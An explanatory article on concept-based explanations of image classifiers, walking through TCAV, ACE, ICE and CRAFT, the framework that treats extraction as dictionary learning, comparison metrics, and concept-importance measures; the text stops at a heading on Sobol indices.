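# Extracting visual concepts from neural networks and estimating their importance in one framework

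## What is a concept-based explanation, and what does it mean to unify its two steps?

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a photograph and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "zebra" or "shovel". A concept-based explanation accounts for one of those scores through visual properties that a person could name, such as fur, stripes or a wheel. Researchers look for these properties in the numbers that the network computes between the pixels and the score. They do this in two steps, finding the concepts and then measuring how much each one matters to the score. Early methods each did both steps in their own way, and researchers relied mostly on intuition to make progress. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) made this criticism in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* and put the two steps into one mathematical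 framework. Some other methods link the steps more closely than this framework does.

### What a heatmap leaves out

The most common explanation of an image classifier is a heatmap. An attribution method measures how much each pixel influences the classifier's score, often by taking the derivative of the score with respect to that pixel, and colours the image by these values. The heatmap shows which region influenced the score, but not whether the colour, texture or shape of the thing in that region was responsible.

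*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a ResNet50, a widely used image network, labels "shovel". The heatmap highlights part of the picture, but a viewer can't tell from it why that part should resemble a shovel. The concept-based explanation identifies two concepts. One matches the dirt that appears in many pictures of shovels, and the other matches the ski pants that people wear to clear snow from a driveway. If that is right, the error makes sense, because shovels appeared with dirt and ski pants in the training pictures, which probably included no astronaut's trousers.

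Viewers may not be able to work out the "what" from the "where" in a heatmap. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption inside each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong, so that a network could come to rely on the object, the caption or both. To find out which, they ran each network on pictures without captions; if accuracy held up, the network had been using the object. They then showed heatmaps to 50 people online and asked how important the object and the caption had been to the model. People answered correctly 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

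The experiment covered only three classes and two kinds of heatmap, but its result is worse for heatmaps than the usual complaint would predict. The caption and the object are in different parts of the picture, and people still could not tell from the heatmaps which part mattered to the model.

### Concepts as directions inside the network

Concept methods look for the missing "what" in the network's internal numbers. A network computes in layers, and one can cut it at any layer into two parts. The encoder $h$ turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers, the activation $a = h(x)$. The head $g$ turns the activation into a score. The whole classifier is then $f(x) = g(h(x))$, or $f = g \circ h$ for short. (*CRAFT* and some later papers swap the two letters.)

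Take the astronaut again. If the cut falls just before the last layer of the ResNet50, the activation $a$ holds 2,048 numbers, and a person can read very little from any one of them. The working assumption of the field is that directions in this 2,048-dimensional space carry meaning even where single numbers do not. A concept vector is a direction that stands for one concept: the more dirt a picture shows, the further its activation should lie along the "dirt" vector. Put $k$ such vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix $V$, and the astronaut's activation becomes, approximately, a weighted sum of them:

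$$a \approx u_1 v_1 + u_2 v_2 + \dots + u_k v_k = uV^\top$$

The weights $u_1, \dots, u_k$, called concept coefficients, measure how much of each concept the activation contains. Since $k$ is far smaller than 2,048, they reduce the photograph to a short list of concept amounts, such as the amounts of dirt and ski pants.

The algorithm returns only vectors. Researchers name each vector, with labels such as "dirt" or "ski pants", by looking at the image crops with the largest coefficient for it and deciding what they have in common. Every concept name in this literature is a human interpretation of this kind, and someone else might choose "grey powder" instead of "dirt".

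### Testing a concept that a person has chosen

The first method to work this way, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) by Kim and colleagues, leaves the choice of concept to the user. Suppose someone wants to know whether stripes matter to the class "zebra". They collect photographs of striped things and a second set of random photographs; for one class, 30 pictures per concept from a search engine were enough. They pass both sets through the encoder and train a linear classifier to tell the two groups of activations apart. The concept vector $v$ is perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary and points from "random" towards "striped".

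That gives a direction, and the next step is to find out what the head does with it. Take a zebra photograph $x$, push its activation a tiny distance $\epsilon$ along $v$, and see how the zebra score changes:

$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{g(h(x) + \epsilon v) - g(h(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla g(h(x)) \cdot v$$

This is a directional derivative. A positive value means slightly more stripe in the activation would raise the zebra score for this photograph. The TCAV score for the class is the share of its photographs with a positive value, so a TCAV score of 0.9 would mean slightly more stripe raises the zebra score in nine out of ten zebra photographs.

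Even a random set of pictures with no shared concept yields a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, against different batches of random pictures and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. They used this test to reject a spurious result in which dots seemed to matter for classifying zebras.

On the captioned pictures, the TCAV scores closely tracked whether each network had relied on the object or on the caption. The 50 participants misread the heatmaps they were shown, but they never saw the TCAV scores, so comparing their answers with the scores does not show how well people would have done using the scores.

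The TCAV score reflects only the sign of a concept's effect on each picture, not its size, so a concept that very slightly raises the zebra output for every zebra picture gets the maximum score of 1. TCAV also uses a first-order approximation, and Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* that it may miss concepts that relate nonlinearly to the output.

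The larger problem is choosing the concept, because TCAV can only test concepts that someone has already thought of and supplied pictures for. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues argue in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019) that the list of possible concepts may be endless and that people may fail to pick the right ones. People tend to test the features they themselves use to recognise a class, but someone checking a model mostly wants to know about the other features the model uses. Using ACE, an early method that extracts concepts automatically, they found that players' jerseys mattered more than the ball to one network's prediction of "basketball", which a TCAV user would have discovered only by thinking to test jerseys.

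### Why finding a concept does not explain a decision

Automatic extraction removes the guess, but the usual method ignores how the classifier gets from activations to a score. A researcher collects the activations of many pictures of one class as the rows of a matrix $A$. Within its constraints, an algorithm then searches for coefficients $U$ and concept vectors $V$ that minimize the reconstruction error, the distance between $A$ and $UV^\top$. This is called dictionary learning because $V$ is a small dictionary of shared vectors whose mixtures approximate the activations. The calculation doesn't use the head $g$, which turns activations into a score.

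Fel and colleagues explain the consequence with photographs of St Bernards. A "grass" concept might be important for describing the network's activations on these photographs but do little to make the network classify them as St Bernards. They offer this as a possibility, not a measurement. To illustrate it with invented numbers, suppose the activation of one photograph consists of 6 units of grass and 2 units of fur, and the head adds 0.1 to the St Bernard score for each unit of grass and 3 for each unit of fur. Grass then makes up three quarters of the description but contributes only 0.6 to the score, while fur contributes 6. A dictionary without grass would reconstruct the activation poorly but barely change the score.

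The second step therefore estimates each concept's importance. It feeds the rebuilt activation through the head, $y = g(uV^\top)$, then varies the coefficients in $u$ and records how $y$ changes. The resulting score for each concept is called a concept attribution. It comes from the same family of methods that produce heatmaps, applied to the entries of $u$ instead of the pixels. In the invented example, fur would score far higher than grass.

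This solves only half of the problem, because an importance score can rank only the concepts that extraction has found. If the dictionary omits a faint direction that has a large weight in the head, no calculation on $u$ can recover it.

### Three meanings of "unification"

Unifying the two steps can mean several things, the most modest of which is describing them in a common mathematical language. The 2023 framework unifies them only in this sense. Fel and colleagues show that the main extraction methods all solve a dictionary-learning problem under different constraints, and that the existing importance measures are all attribution methods applied to concept coefficients. Researchers can therefore compare methods with the same metrics and borrow tools from these two older fields. Fel and colleagues derive seven new importance measures this way. But the two steps still run in sequence. The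 importance calculation starts only after extraction finishes, and $V$ stays fixed throughout it. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, extend the common language to a wider range of methods. They also describe their contribution as a shared formulation and analysis, with no new explanation method.

A single training objective can link the two steps more closely by letting predictions influence the concepts. Yeh and colleagues (2019) adjusted the concept vectors, together with a small network that maps concept scores back to activations, so that the unchanged head would still pick the correct class. *FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty for altered predictions to the reconstruction error. Such an objective makes the dictionary more likely to include a faint direction that strongly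 affects the output. Both methods still calculate importance separately, after they have learned the concepts.

The most ambitious version is a single model that finds and weighs concepts as it classifies. In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) designed a classifier in which one component computes how strongly each concept is present in the image and another computes how relevant each concept is to the class. In the simplest form, the class score is the sum of presence times relevance over all concepts. Training adjusts both components at once and rewards correct classification, relevance values that stay stable across similar images, and concepts that retain enough information to rebuild the image. *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (2023) describes BotCL, a model that learns concepts while learning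 to classify and computes class scores from their presence values.

In such a model, the explanation is part of the calculation that produces the score, so there is no gap between the two steps. But it explains a new model, so someone who already has a good classifier would have to replace it. Kim and colleagues gave this as a reason to develop methods that leave the network unchanged. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola themselves accept that explanation after the fact may be the only option for a model that is already trained.

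### Faithfulness and completeness

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model uses to decide. It can rarely be checked directly because, as Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola note, researchers seldom know a feature's true influence. They rely instead on indirect tests, such as removing the feature and observing the output, and each test measures only part of faithfulness.

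Model completeness is how well the model's output can be recovered from the concept coefficients alone. Yeh and colleagues introduced the idea because a researcher might find ten concepts that all score as important and still be far from accounting for the model's predictions.

Attribution completeness holds when the importance scores of all the concepts, plus a baseline for the case where every concept is absent, add up to the model's output. Kůr and colleagues warn that in every method that works through rebuilt activations, the scores describe the rebuilt prediction $g(uV^\top)$, which can differ from the original $f(x)$. For the astronaut, the contributions of dirt, ski pants and the other concepts could add up exactly to a "shovel" score that differs from the network's score for the actual photograph.

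## How are concepts extracted from a network's activations?

Extraction fixes the concept vectors in $V$ and loses whatever they cannot express, so any gap between the original prediction and the rebuilt one, $g(uV^\top)$, begins at this step. ACE (2019), ICE (2020) and CRAFT (2022) shaped how researchers extract concepts. All three methods gather activations for many small parts of the pictures of one class, then look for a few vectors that summarise those activations. They differ in what counts as a part and in the algorithm that summarises the activations.

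### ACE: clustering pieces of images

ACE, short for Automated Concept-based Explanations, starts from 50 training photographs of one class, such as police vans. Ghorbani and colleagues use a fast algorithm that groups similar neighbouring pixels to divide each photograph three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, so that the largest segments can capture whole objects and the smaller ones object parts and textures. They resize each segment to fit the network's input, fill the empty space with grey, and record the activations it produces at a late layer of Inception-V3, a widely used image classifier.

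Earlier work found that pictures that look alike to people tend to have activations close together in the late layers of such networks, so Ghorbani and colleagues then use the k-means algorithm to group the activations. It places 25 centres among the activations, assigns each activation to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. Each cluster is a candidate concept. Ideally, one cluster holds tyres, another pieces of the word "Police", and another asphalt.

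Many clusters are less tidy than that, so Ghorbani and colleagues keep only the 40 segments nearest to each centre and drop clusters that have very few members or come from only a few photographs. A lawn that fills one picture, for example, can produce many near-identical segments that form a tight cluster, even though grass has little to do with police vans. ACE then computes a TCAV score for each remaining cluster, using its segments as the example pictures that a TCAV user would otherwise collect by hand.

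The cleaning discards most of the segments. Three passes produce about 145 segments per photograph, or some 7,250 for the class, but 25 clusters of 40 segments can hold at most 1,000. In *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) object that ACE runs only one way, from the model to the explanation. Because the clusters can't be turned back into a prediction, nobody can tell how much the prediction depended on the discarded segments, or on the differences between a segment and the centre of its cluster.

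ACE has other weaknesses. The grey filling may affect the activations, as Fel and colleagues point out in *CRAFT*. Clusters can also duplicate each other. For one class, ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces as three concepts with similarly high scores, and Ghorbani and colleagues could not tell whether the network represents them differently or ACE had split one concept into three. A few clusters made no visual sense, but none of these ranked among the five most important concepts for any of the 100 classes studied.

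### ICE: factorizing the feature map

Zhang and colleagues built ICE (Invertible Concept-based Explanations) so that one could measure the loss. A late convolutional layer already divides the image into a grid, called a feature map, and ICE uses this grid instead of cutting up the image. In a ResNet50 with the usual input size, the last feature map has 7 by 7 positions, with 2,048 numbers at each. Because the network applies the same weights at every position, these numbers describe each region of the image in the same terms.

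ICE makes every position in the 7-by-7 grid a separate row of the activation matrix $A$, so 100 photographs give 4,900 rows. It then approximates $A$ by $UV^\top$ using non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which allows no negative numbers in $U$ or $V$. Each position gets its own coefficients, and laying these out on the grid gives a heatmap of where each concept appears.

The inverse multiplies $U$ by $V^\top$ to rebuild a feature map of the original shape, which the head $g$ can process like any other. Zhang and colleagues compare the head's outputs for the rebuilt and original activations in two ways. They count how often the predicted labels match, where higher is better, and they measure how far the class score moves relative to its size, a form of fidelity error where lower is better. ACE has no counterpart to either measure.

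To see how the loss depends on the method, they compared NMF with k-means and principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way of compressing data. They fitted dictionaries of 5 to 50 concepts for each of the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and for 200 species of birds. PCA preserved the predictions best and k-means worst. NMF came close to PCA, though it fell further behind as the number of concepts grew. With 30 or more concepts, classifying from the rebuilt activations lowered accuracy by 2 to 5% for NMF and PCA.

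ICE puts the activations from all positions into one matrix and fits one dictionary to them, so two patches of grass with the same activation get the same coefficients wherever they are in the picture. They would get different coefficients only if the network produced different activations for them, for instance because of what surrounds each patch. Fel and colleagues therefore seem mistaken when they say in *CRAFT* that ICE finds localized concepts, with grass at the bottom of a picture counting as a different concept from grass at the top.

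### CRAFT: factorizing crops, then splitting the concepts again

CRAFT (Concept Recursive Activation Factorization) also uses NMF but applies it to crops. Fel and colleagues first collect the images that the model assigns to a class, whether or not the model is right. This matters if the aim is to explain errors, because the "shovel" set can then include the astronaut from the previous section, whose photograph the model classified as "shovel" despite its different label.

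They then take random rectangular crops of these images and enlarge them to the input size. Modern networks are trained on cropped and resized images, so a crop should be closer to their training data than a segment surrounded by grey. For a convolutional network, they average each crop's feature map over all positions, which gives one activation vector per crop. These vectors form the rows of $A$, which NMF factorizes into 25 concepts.

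For a new image, $V$ stays fixed and only the coefficients are unknown. CRAFT finds them by solving

$$\min_{u \ge 0} \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert h(x) - uV^\top \rVert^2$$

which means looking for the non-negative mixture of known concept vectors that comes closest to the new activation. This smaller problem is convex, so an algorithm that keeps reducing the error cannot get stuck at a second-best solution.

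The "recursive" part deals with concepts that people can't make sense of. To separate its classes by the last layer, a classifier pulls the activations of each class together, an effect known as neural collapse. Fel and colleagues argue that visually different things can merge into one concept in the process. They take the 10% of crops with the largest coefficient for the puzzling concept, run them through the network only as far as an earlier layer, and apply NMF to those activations to get sub-concepts. In a small test, people judged that a crop fitted its sub-concept better than the parent concept about three times in four.

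The sub-concepts are directions in the earlier layer's activation space, which has different axes from the parent's and often a different number of dimensions, so they do not divide the parent's coefficient into shares. For example, splitting "parachute" crops into canopy and sky shows more clearly what the parent concept contains, but finding out how much the canopy matters to the score requires a new estimate with a different head.

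### One problem with different constraints

Clustering segments and factorizing feature maps look like different kinds of operation. The 2023 framework of Fel and colleagues treats both as the same minimization:

$$(U^\star, V^\star) = \arg\min_{U,V}\ \lVert A - UV^\top \rVert_F^2$$

The squared Frobenius norm on the right is the sum of the squared entries of the difference between the original matrix and the rebuilt one. Each row of $A$ corresponds to one segment, grid position or crop, depending on the method. Researchers solve the problem separately for each class.

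Without further conditions the problem has endlessly many solutions. For any invertible $k \times k$ matrix $M$, one can replace $U$ by $UM$ and $V^\top$ by $M^{-1}V^\top$, and the product does not change. The error is identical but the concept vectors are different. Something else has to select among them, and in each method a constraint does much of this work:

$$\begin{cases} \text{each row of } U \text{ contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros} & \text{(k-means, used in ACE)} \\ V^\top V = I & \text{(PCA)} \\ U \ge 0,\ V \ge 0 & \text{(NMF, used in ICE and CRAFT)} \end{cases}$$

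Under the k-means constraint, each row $u$ has a single 1. If it is in place $j$, then $uV^\top$ is the concept vector $v_j$, and the error for that activation is its squared distance from $v_j$. The best choice of $j$ is therefore the index of the nearest concept vector. Once these choices are fixed, the best $v_j$ is the average of the activations assigned to it. The k-means algorithm alternates between these two steps.

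The PCA constraint requires the concept vectors to have length one and to stand at right angles to each other. This costs nothing in accuracy. With $k$ vectors, the rebuilt activations must lie in a flat $k$-dimensional slice of the space, and any such slice can be described by perpendicular vectors. PCA finds the slice with the smallest possible error, a result known as the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem. (In practice PCA first subtracts the average activation, so its vectors are the directions in which the data vary most.)

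In NMF, the amount of a concept such as fur can't be negative, and neither can any entry in a concept's vector, so concepts can only add to each other and can't cancel each other out, even in part. The method needs activations without negative values, which most convolutional networks have because they pass each layer's output through ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero.

Other constraints fit the same template. A sparse autoencoder computes $U$ with a small trained network and limits how many coefficients can be nonzero. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) adds archetypal analysis, which requires every concept vector to be a weighted average of real activations. Each concept vector therefore stays inside the region that the real activations enclose, although it can still fall in an empty gap between two groups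 of them.

The template describes only the middle part of each method. It starts from the matrix $A$, whose contents depend on the earlier choice of segments or crops, and it doesn't account for ACE's rule of keeping 40 segments per cluster.

### A worked example

Suppose activations have only two numbers, and the dictionary holds the concept vectors $v_1 = (1,0)$ and $v_2 = (1,1)$. An image has the activation $(3,1)$. With the coefficients $(2,1)$ the dictionary rebuilds it exactly:

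$$2\,(1,0) + 1\,(1,1) = (3,1)$$

Under the k-means constraint, only one of the two vectors can represent the same activation. The activation's distance from $(1,0)$ is $\sqrt{2^2 + 1^2} \approx 2.24$, and its distance from $(1,1)$ is $\sqrt{2^2 + 0^2} = 2$. K-means therefore assigns it to $(1,1)$, with coefficients $(0,1)$ and an error of 2. This description omits the first concept, even though the image contained twice as much of it as of the second.

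PCA could not return this dictionary, because $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ are not at right angles. NMF could, but it could not rebuild every activation exactly. Rebuilding the activation $(1,3)$ from these two vectors requires the coefficients $(-2,3)$, and NMF does not allow negative coefficients. The closest point it can reach is $(2,2)$, using the coefficients $(0,2)$, with an error of about 1.41. Rocchi and colleagues describe this limit geometrically. The non-negative mixtures of a set of concept vectors fill a cone, here the wedge between the directions $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, and the dictionary can rebuild an activation exactly only if the activation lies in that cone.

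The dictionary $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ also rebuilds $(3,1)$ exactly, with coefficients $(3,1)$. Its cone contains the first dictionary's cone, so it can rebuild without error every activation that the first can. Both dictionaries satisfy the NMF constraint, but they describe the image differently. The ratio of the two concepts is 2 to 1 under the first dictionary and 3 to 1 under the second, and the second concept vector is different. Reconstruction error can't be used to choose between them. Rocchi and colleagues call this non-identifiability, and they consider it a fundamental limit on discovering concepts without human labels.

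NMF has a practical version of the same problem. Finding the best factorization is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. Programs therefore fix $V$ and improve $U$, then fix $U$ and improve $V$, until neither changes much. The result can depend on the starting values. In *CRAFT*, Fel and colleagues acknowledge that the solution may not be unique but find the low variance between runs in their experiments reassuring. Those experiments used five random seeds and measured how the class score changed as they removed or added concepts. Similar score curves suggest that the importance rankings are reliable as a whole, but two different dictionaries could produce similar curves.

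### Measuring the trade-offs

The 2023 framework paper compares the three constraints by extracting concepts from the next-to-last layer of the image networks EfficientNetV2, ResNet50 and MobileNetV2. It uses ten ImageNet classes, with 16,000 images per class, and scores the results on five metrics. The images were presumably crops, since ImageNet's training set has no more than 1,300 photographs of any one class.

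*Relative error* is the reconstruction error divided by the size of the original activations. A perfect reconstruction scores 0, and a matrix of all zeros scores 1.

*Sparsity* concerns how many concepts each activation uses. Fel and colleagues' text defines it as the share of coefficients that are not zero, which would be $1/k$ for k-means with $k$ concepts. Their table must instead report the share that are zero, because it gives k-means 0.95 and PCA 0.00 and marks higher values as better. Fel (2024) repeats the text's definition unchanged in his thesis, *Sparks of Explainability*. The k-means figure also implies that the comparison used about 20 concepts, since one non-zero coefficient in 20 leaves 95% zeros.

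*Stability* measures whether different samples of images lead to the same concepts. Fel and colleagues extract concepts from several subsets of 1,000 images, pair the most similar vectors, and compute the cosine similarity of each pair, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The table also marks lower values as better for this measure, so it must show a distance, such as one minus the similarity, which would be better called "instability".

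*FID* is the 1-Wasserstein distance between the rebuilt activations and the originals, treated as two sets of points. This is the smallest average distance the points in one set must move to turn it into the other. Elsewhere, FID usually refers to a different measure, used to judge generated images.

*OOD*, for "out of distribution", measures how far each rebuilt activation lies from the nearest real ones. A large value means the head $g$ is receiving inputs unlike any it normally processes, so its output may be misleading.

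| ResNet50, average over ten classes | PCA | k-means | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative error (lower is better) | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Sparsity, as share of zeros (higher is better) | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Instability (lower is better) | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| FID (lower is better) | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| OOD (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

PCA has the smallest error that any $k$ vectors can achieve. Every k-means solution is also a valid NMF solution, because its coefficients (a single 1 and zeros) and its vectors (averages of non-negative activations) are all non-negative. So if each algorithm finds its optimum, NMF's error must fall between the other two. In the experiment, NMF's error is only 0.02 or 0.03 higher than PCA's on all three networks, and the error of k-means is another 0.09 higher.

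All the errors are large in absolute terms. Even PCA's error is 0.54 of the size of ResNet50's activations and 0.73 of the size of MobileNetV2's, so the 20 concepts leave out much of what the networks compute about these images. None of the five metrics involves the head, so they don't measure whether the missing part matters to the score.

### Is NMF the right compromise?

Fel and colleagues conclude that NMF offers the best balance and use it for the rest of their work. The figures reasonably support this conclusion, since NMF is never alone in last place on any metric for any of the three networks, while PCA and k-means each are at least once.

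The case against PCA is the stronger half of the argument. Every activation uses all the PCA directions, so a person would have to consider 20 concepts for each picture. Since the coefficients can be negative, some concepts would stand for the removal of something. PCA can also reconstruct activations with negative values, which the network cannot produce after ReLU. And because PCA captures variation, it can miss a concept that all the images share. Fel and colleagues give the example of dog heads, which PCA might give little weight to for the class "dog" if every picture contains one.

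PCA's poor stability score deserves some caution. A principal direction has no natural sign, since $v$ and $-v$ describe the same line, so two samples can yield opposite versions of it. Fel and colleagues mention no correction for this. The metric also favours the other two methods. Vectors without negative entries can never point in opposite directions, and the cluster centres of a single class are likely to resemble each other because they are all averages of similar activations. Interpreting the scores fairly requires knowing how similar two unrelated concepts from the same dictionary are, but the table has no such baseline.

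The choice between NMF and k-means is less clear. K-means is more stable and far sparser, and its rebuilt activations are at least as close to real ones as NMF's. But as the worked example shows, it cannot describe an image as a mixture of concepts. Zhang and colleagues add that k-means groups points by distance, while a concept is meant to be a direction. A faint and a strong version of the same concept, such as $(1,1)$ and $(3,3)$, can end up in two clusters, whereas NMF needs only one vector, with coefficients 1 and 3. This may be one cause of duplicate concepts like ACE's ocean surfaces.

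With 20 concepts, NMF still uses about 11 to represent the average activation on ResNet50, where only 44% of its coefficients are zero, and six or seven on the other two networks. In Zhang and colleagues' study, participants recognised NMF concepts more accurately than PCA concepts in all three set-ups, but reliably more accurately than k-means concepts in only one. NMF is a sensible default when each crop shows several things. If each piece of image contains just one thing, as ACE's segments should, k-means loses much less by assigning it a single concept.

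### Which layer to use

All three methods work on late layers. Kim and colleagues had already shown that earlier layers are better at matching colours and textures, and later ones at matching objects. Ghorbani and colleagues tried several layers of Inception-V3 and chose one near the end as a trade-off. Zhang and colleagues prefer the last feature map. Only an average and a weighted sum separate it from the class score, so a concept has the same weight for every image, whereas at earlier layers its effect can vary from one image to the next.

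Fel and colleagues tested the choice of layer by computing their metrics at four successive blocks of a ResNet50, and they report a trend in favour of the last block. The test covers only one network and ten classes, and the better scores at the last block could partly reflect a loss of detail. If the activations of each class cluster more tightly near the output, a few vectors will reconstruct them more easily there, and different samples of images will yield more similar dictionaries. According to *CRAFT*, this clustering also merges distinct concepts into one.

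The two findings are compatible, since the best layer depends on the purpose. The last layer is the best place to start for connecting concepts to the score, because little computation lies between them. It is less suitable for finding out what a blended concept consists of, so CRAFT returns to an earlier layer to recover that detail. Someone who wants to know whether a network relies on texture may do better to start at an earlier layer.

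### How many concepts, and from what pieces

The user has to choose the number of concepts, $k$. ACE begins with 25 clusters and CRAFT uses 25 concepts throughout, while ICE's user study used 10. A larger $k$ lowers the reconstruction error and better preserves the network's predictions, but gives people more vectors to look at and name. Zhang and colleagues suggest deciding how much fidelity is needed and letting the computer search for a $k$ that achieves it.

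Raising $k$ can change the existing concepts as well as add new ones. For example, if the activations are $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, NMF with $k = 1$ finds the direction $(1, 0.62)$, a blend of the two. With $k = 2$, it can return $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ themselves instead. PCA without subtracting the average would keep $(1, 0.62)$ and add the perpendicular direction $(-0.62, 1)$. So an NMF concept found with $k = 10$ may have no counterpart at $k = 11$, and a claim that a network "has" a concept is safer if the concept appears at several values of $k$.

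The image pieces a method uses limit the concepts it can find. Small segments or crops favour textures and parts, and can't show the overall shape of a large object, so ACE cuts each photograph at three scales. Large crops take in more of the scene, but CRAFT averages the activations over the whole crop, so the signal from a badge that affects only one of 49 positions is divided by 49. ICE avoids this averaging by keeping the positions separate, although in a late layer each position can depend on a wide area of the picture.

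The crops also determine which concepts the factorization can separate. Suppose that every crop of a person clearing snow showed trousers and snow in the same proportion. The coefficients for trousers and snow would always rise and fall together, so a single vector could represent both. No constraint on $U$ and $V$ would reliably separate them, because nothing in $A$ distinguishes them. The factorization can separate them only if some crops show trousers without snow, or snow without trousers. Smaller and more varied crops make this more likely, as does a larger set of images. Fel and colleagues warn in *CRAFT* that the concepts may be worse for classes with few examples, which limits the method in fields where images are scarce.

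## How is the importance of an extracted concept calculated?

Extraction ignores the head $g$, so to measure how much each concept matters, researchers run the head on the rebuilt activation and treat the output as a function of the coefficients:

$$y(u) = g(uV^\top)$$

With $V$ fixed, the output $y$ depends only on the $k$ coefficients. This output is usually the logit, the class score before the network converts its scores into probabilities. A ResNet50 takes about 150,000 numbers as input for a photograph (224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each), while $y$ may have only 25 inputs. Any attribution method that scores pixels can score these 25 inputs instead. Fel and colleagues write out nine such methods in their 2023 framework. Earlier concept methods had used only two of them, the gradient (in TCAV) and Sobol indices (in CRAFT).

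Many of the nine methods compare the image with a baseline in which a concept is removed by setting its coefficient to zero. This suits NMF, where zero is the smallest possible amount. It suits PCA less well, because a zero coefficient there usually represents an average amount of the concept rather than its absence.

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) sorts attribution methods by the access they need to the network. Gradient-based methods work backwards through the network's internal calculations, while perturbation-based methods only need to change the input and record the output.

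### Scores based on the gradient

The simplest score is the derivative of the output with respect to one coefficient:

$$\varphi_i^{\text{grad}}(u) = \frac{\partial y}{\partial u_i} = \nabla g(uV^\top) \cdot v_i$$

The directional derivative from TCAV measures how fast the class score rises as one adds a little more of concept $i$. Here it is taken at the reconstructed activation instead of the original one.

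The gradient does not depend on how much of the concept the image contains. In the invented St Bernard example, where the activation contained 6 units of grass and 2 of fur, the gradient is 0.1 for grass and 3 for fur, and it would still be 3 for fur in a photograph with no fur.

The gradient also depends on the arbitrary scale of the concept vectors. Doubling the length of the vector $v_i$ and halving every coefficient $u_i$ leaves the rebuilt activations unchanged but doubles the gradient for concept $i$. NMF does not fix the lengths of its vectors, so a ranking by gradient can change even when the network and the reconstruction stay the same. TCAV avoids this problem because it keeps only the sign of the derivative.

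*Gradient times input* multiplies the derivative by the coefficient:

$$\varphi_i^{\text{GI}}(u) = u_i \, \frac{\partial y}{\partial u_i}$$

This gives 0.6 for grass and 6 for fur, which is how much each concept adds to the St Bernard score. The choice of units doesn't matter, since doubling the gradient and halving the coefficient doesn't change the product. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) describes the difference between the two scores as sensitivity versus contribution. The idea comes from linear models, where the product is exactly what a feature contributes.

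In a nonlinear model, the derivative describes the model's behavior only near one point, which may be unrepresentative. Suppose a zebra score rises by 1 as the stripe coefficient goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. For a photograph with a stripe coefficient of 4, the gradient is 0, and so is gradient times input, even though removing the stripes would lower the score by 1. According to *Guided by Stars* (2025), Sundararajan and colleagues introduced *integrated gradients* in 2017 because of noise and this kind of saturation.

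Integrated gradients follows a straight path from the baseline to the image and averages the gradient along the way. With a baseline of zero, the formula is

$$\varphi_i^{\text{IG}}(u) = u_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial u_i}(\alpha u)\, d\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ runs from 0 (no concepts) to 1 (the full image), and the derivative is the one at the point $\alpha u$. In the stripe example, the gradient is 1 over the first quarter of the path and 0 over the rest. Its average is ¼, and multiplying by the coefficient of 4 gives 1, the amount that the stripes actually add. In practice Fel and colleagues approximate the integral with 30 points. (The main text of their paper prints a path that joins the image to the baseline only if the baseline is zero. The appendix has the general formula right.)

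Two other methods, SmoothGrad and VarGrad, add small random amounts to the coefficients and compute the gradient, repeating this 30 times in these experiments. SmoothGrad averages the gradients, while VarGrad takes their variance to measure how much the gradient varies around the image. Both methods add noise of the same size to every coefficient, so NMF coefficients that start at zero will often become negative, which NMF itself never produces.

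### Scores based on removing concepts

*Occlusion* sets one coefficient to zero and records how far the output falls:

$$\varphi_i^{\text{occ}}(u) = y(u) - y(u \text{ with } u_i = 0)$$

This calculation needs one extra run of the head per concept, and the result is easy to interpret. A score of 6 for fur means that the St Bernard score drops by 6 when fur is removed from the rebuilt activation and everything else stays the same. Kůr and colleagues also analyse the opposite procedure, *insertion*, which starts with all coefficients at zero, adds concept $i$ alone and measures how much the output rises.

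*RISE* removes many concepts at once. It draws a random mask $m$ of $k$ numbers between 0 and 1 and multiplies each coefficient by its own mask entry, so that some concepts almost vanish and others stay nearly whole. The score for concept $i$ is the average output over masks that leave concept $i$ untouched:

$$\varphi_i^{\text{RISE}}(u) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, y(u \odot m) \mid m_i = 1 \,\big]$$

Here $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Fur gets a high score if the output tends to be high whenever fur is fully present, whatever happens to the other concepts. The score is an average output, not a difference, so it includes part of what the other concepts contribute.

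The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) uses masks that switch each concept fully on or off, then measures the statistical dependence between a concept's on/off state and the output. A score near zero means that knowing whether the concept was on barely helps predict the output. HSIC can detect nonlinear dependence, but its value does not translate directly into units of the class score.

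### How CRAFT uses Sobol indices

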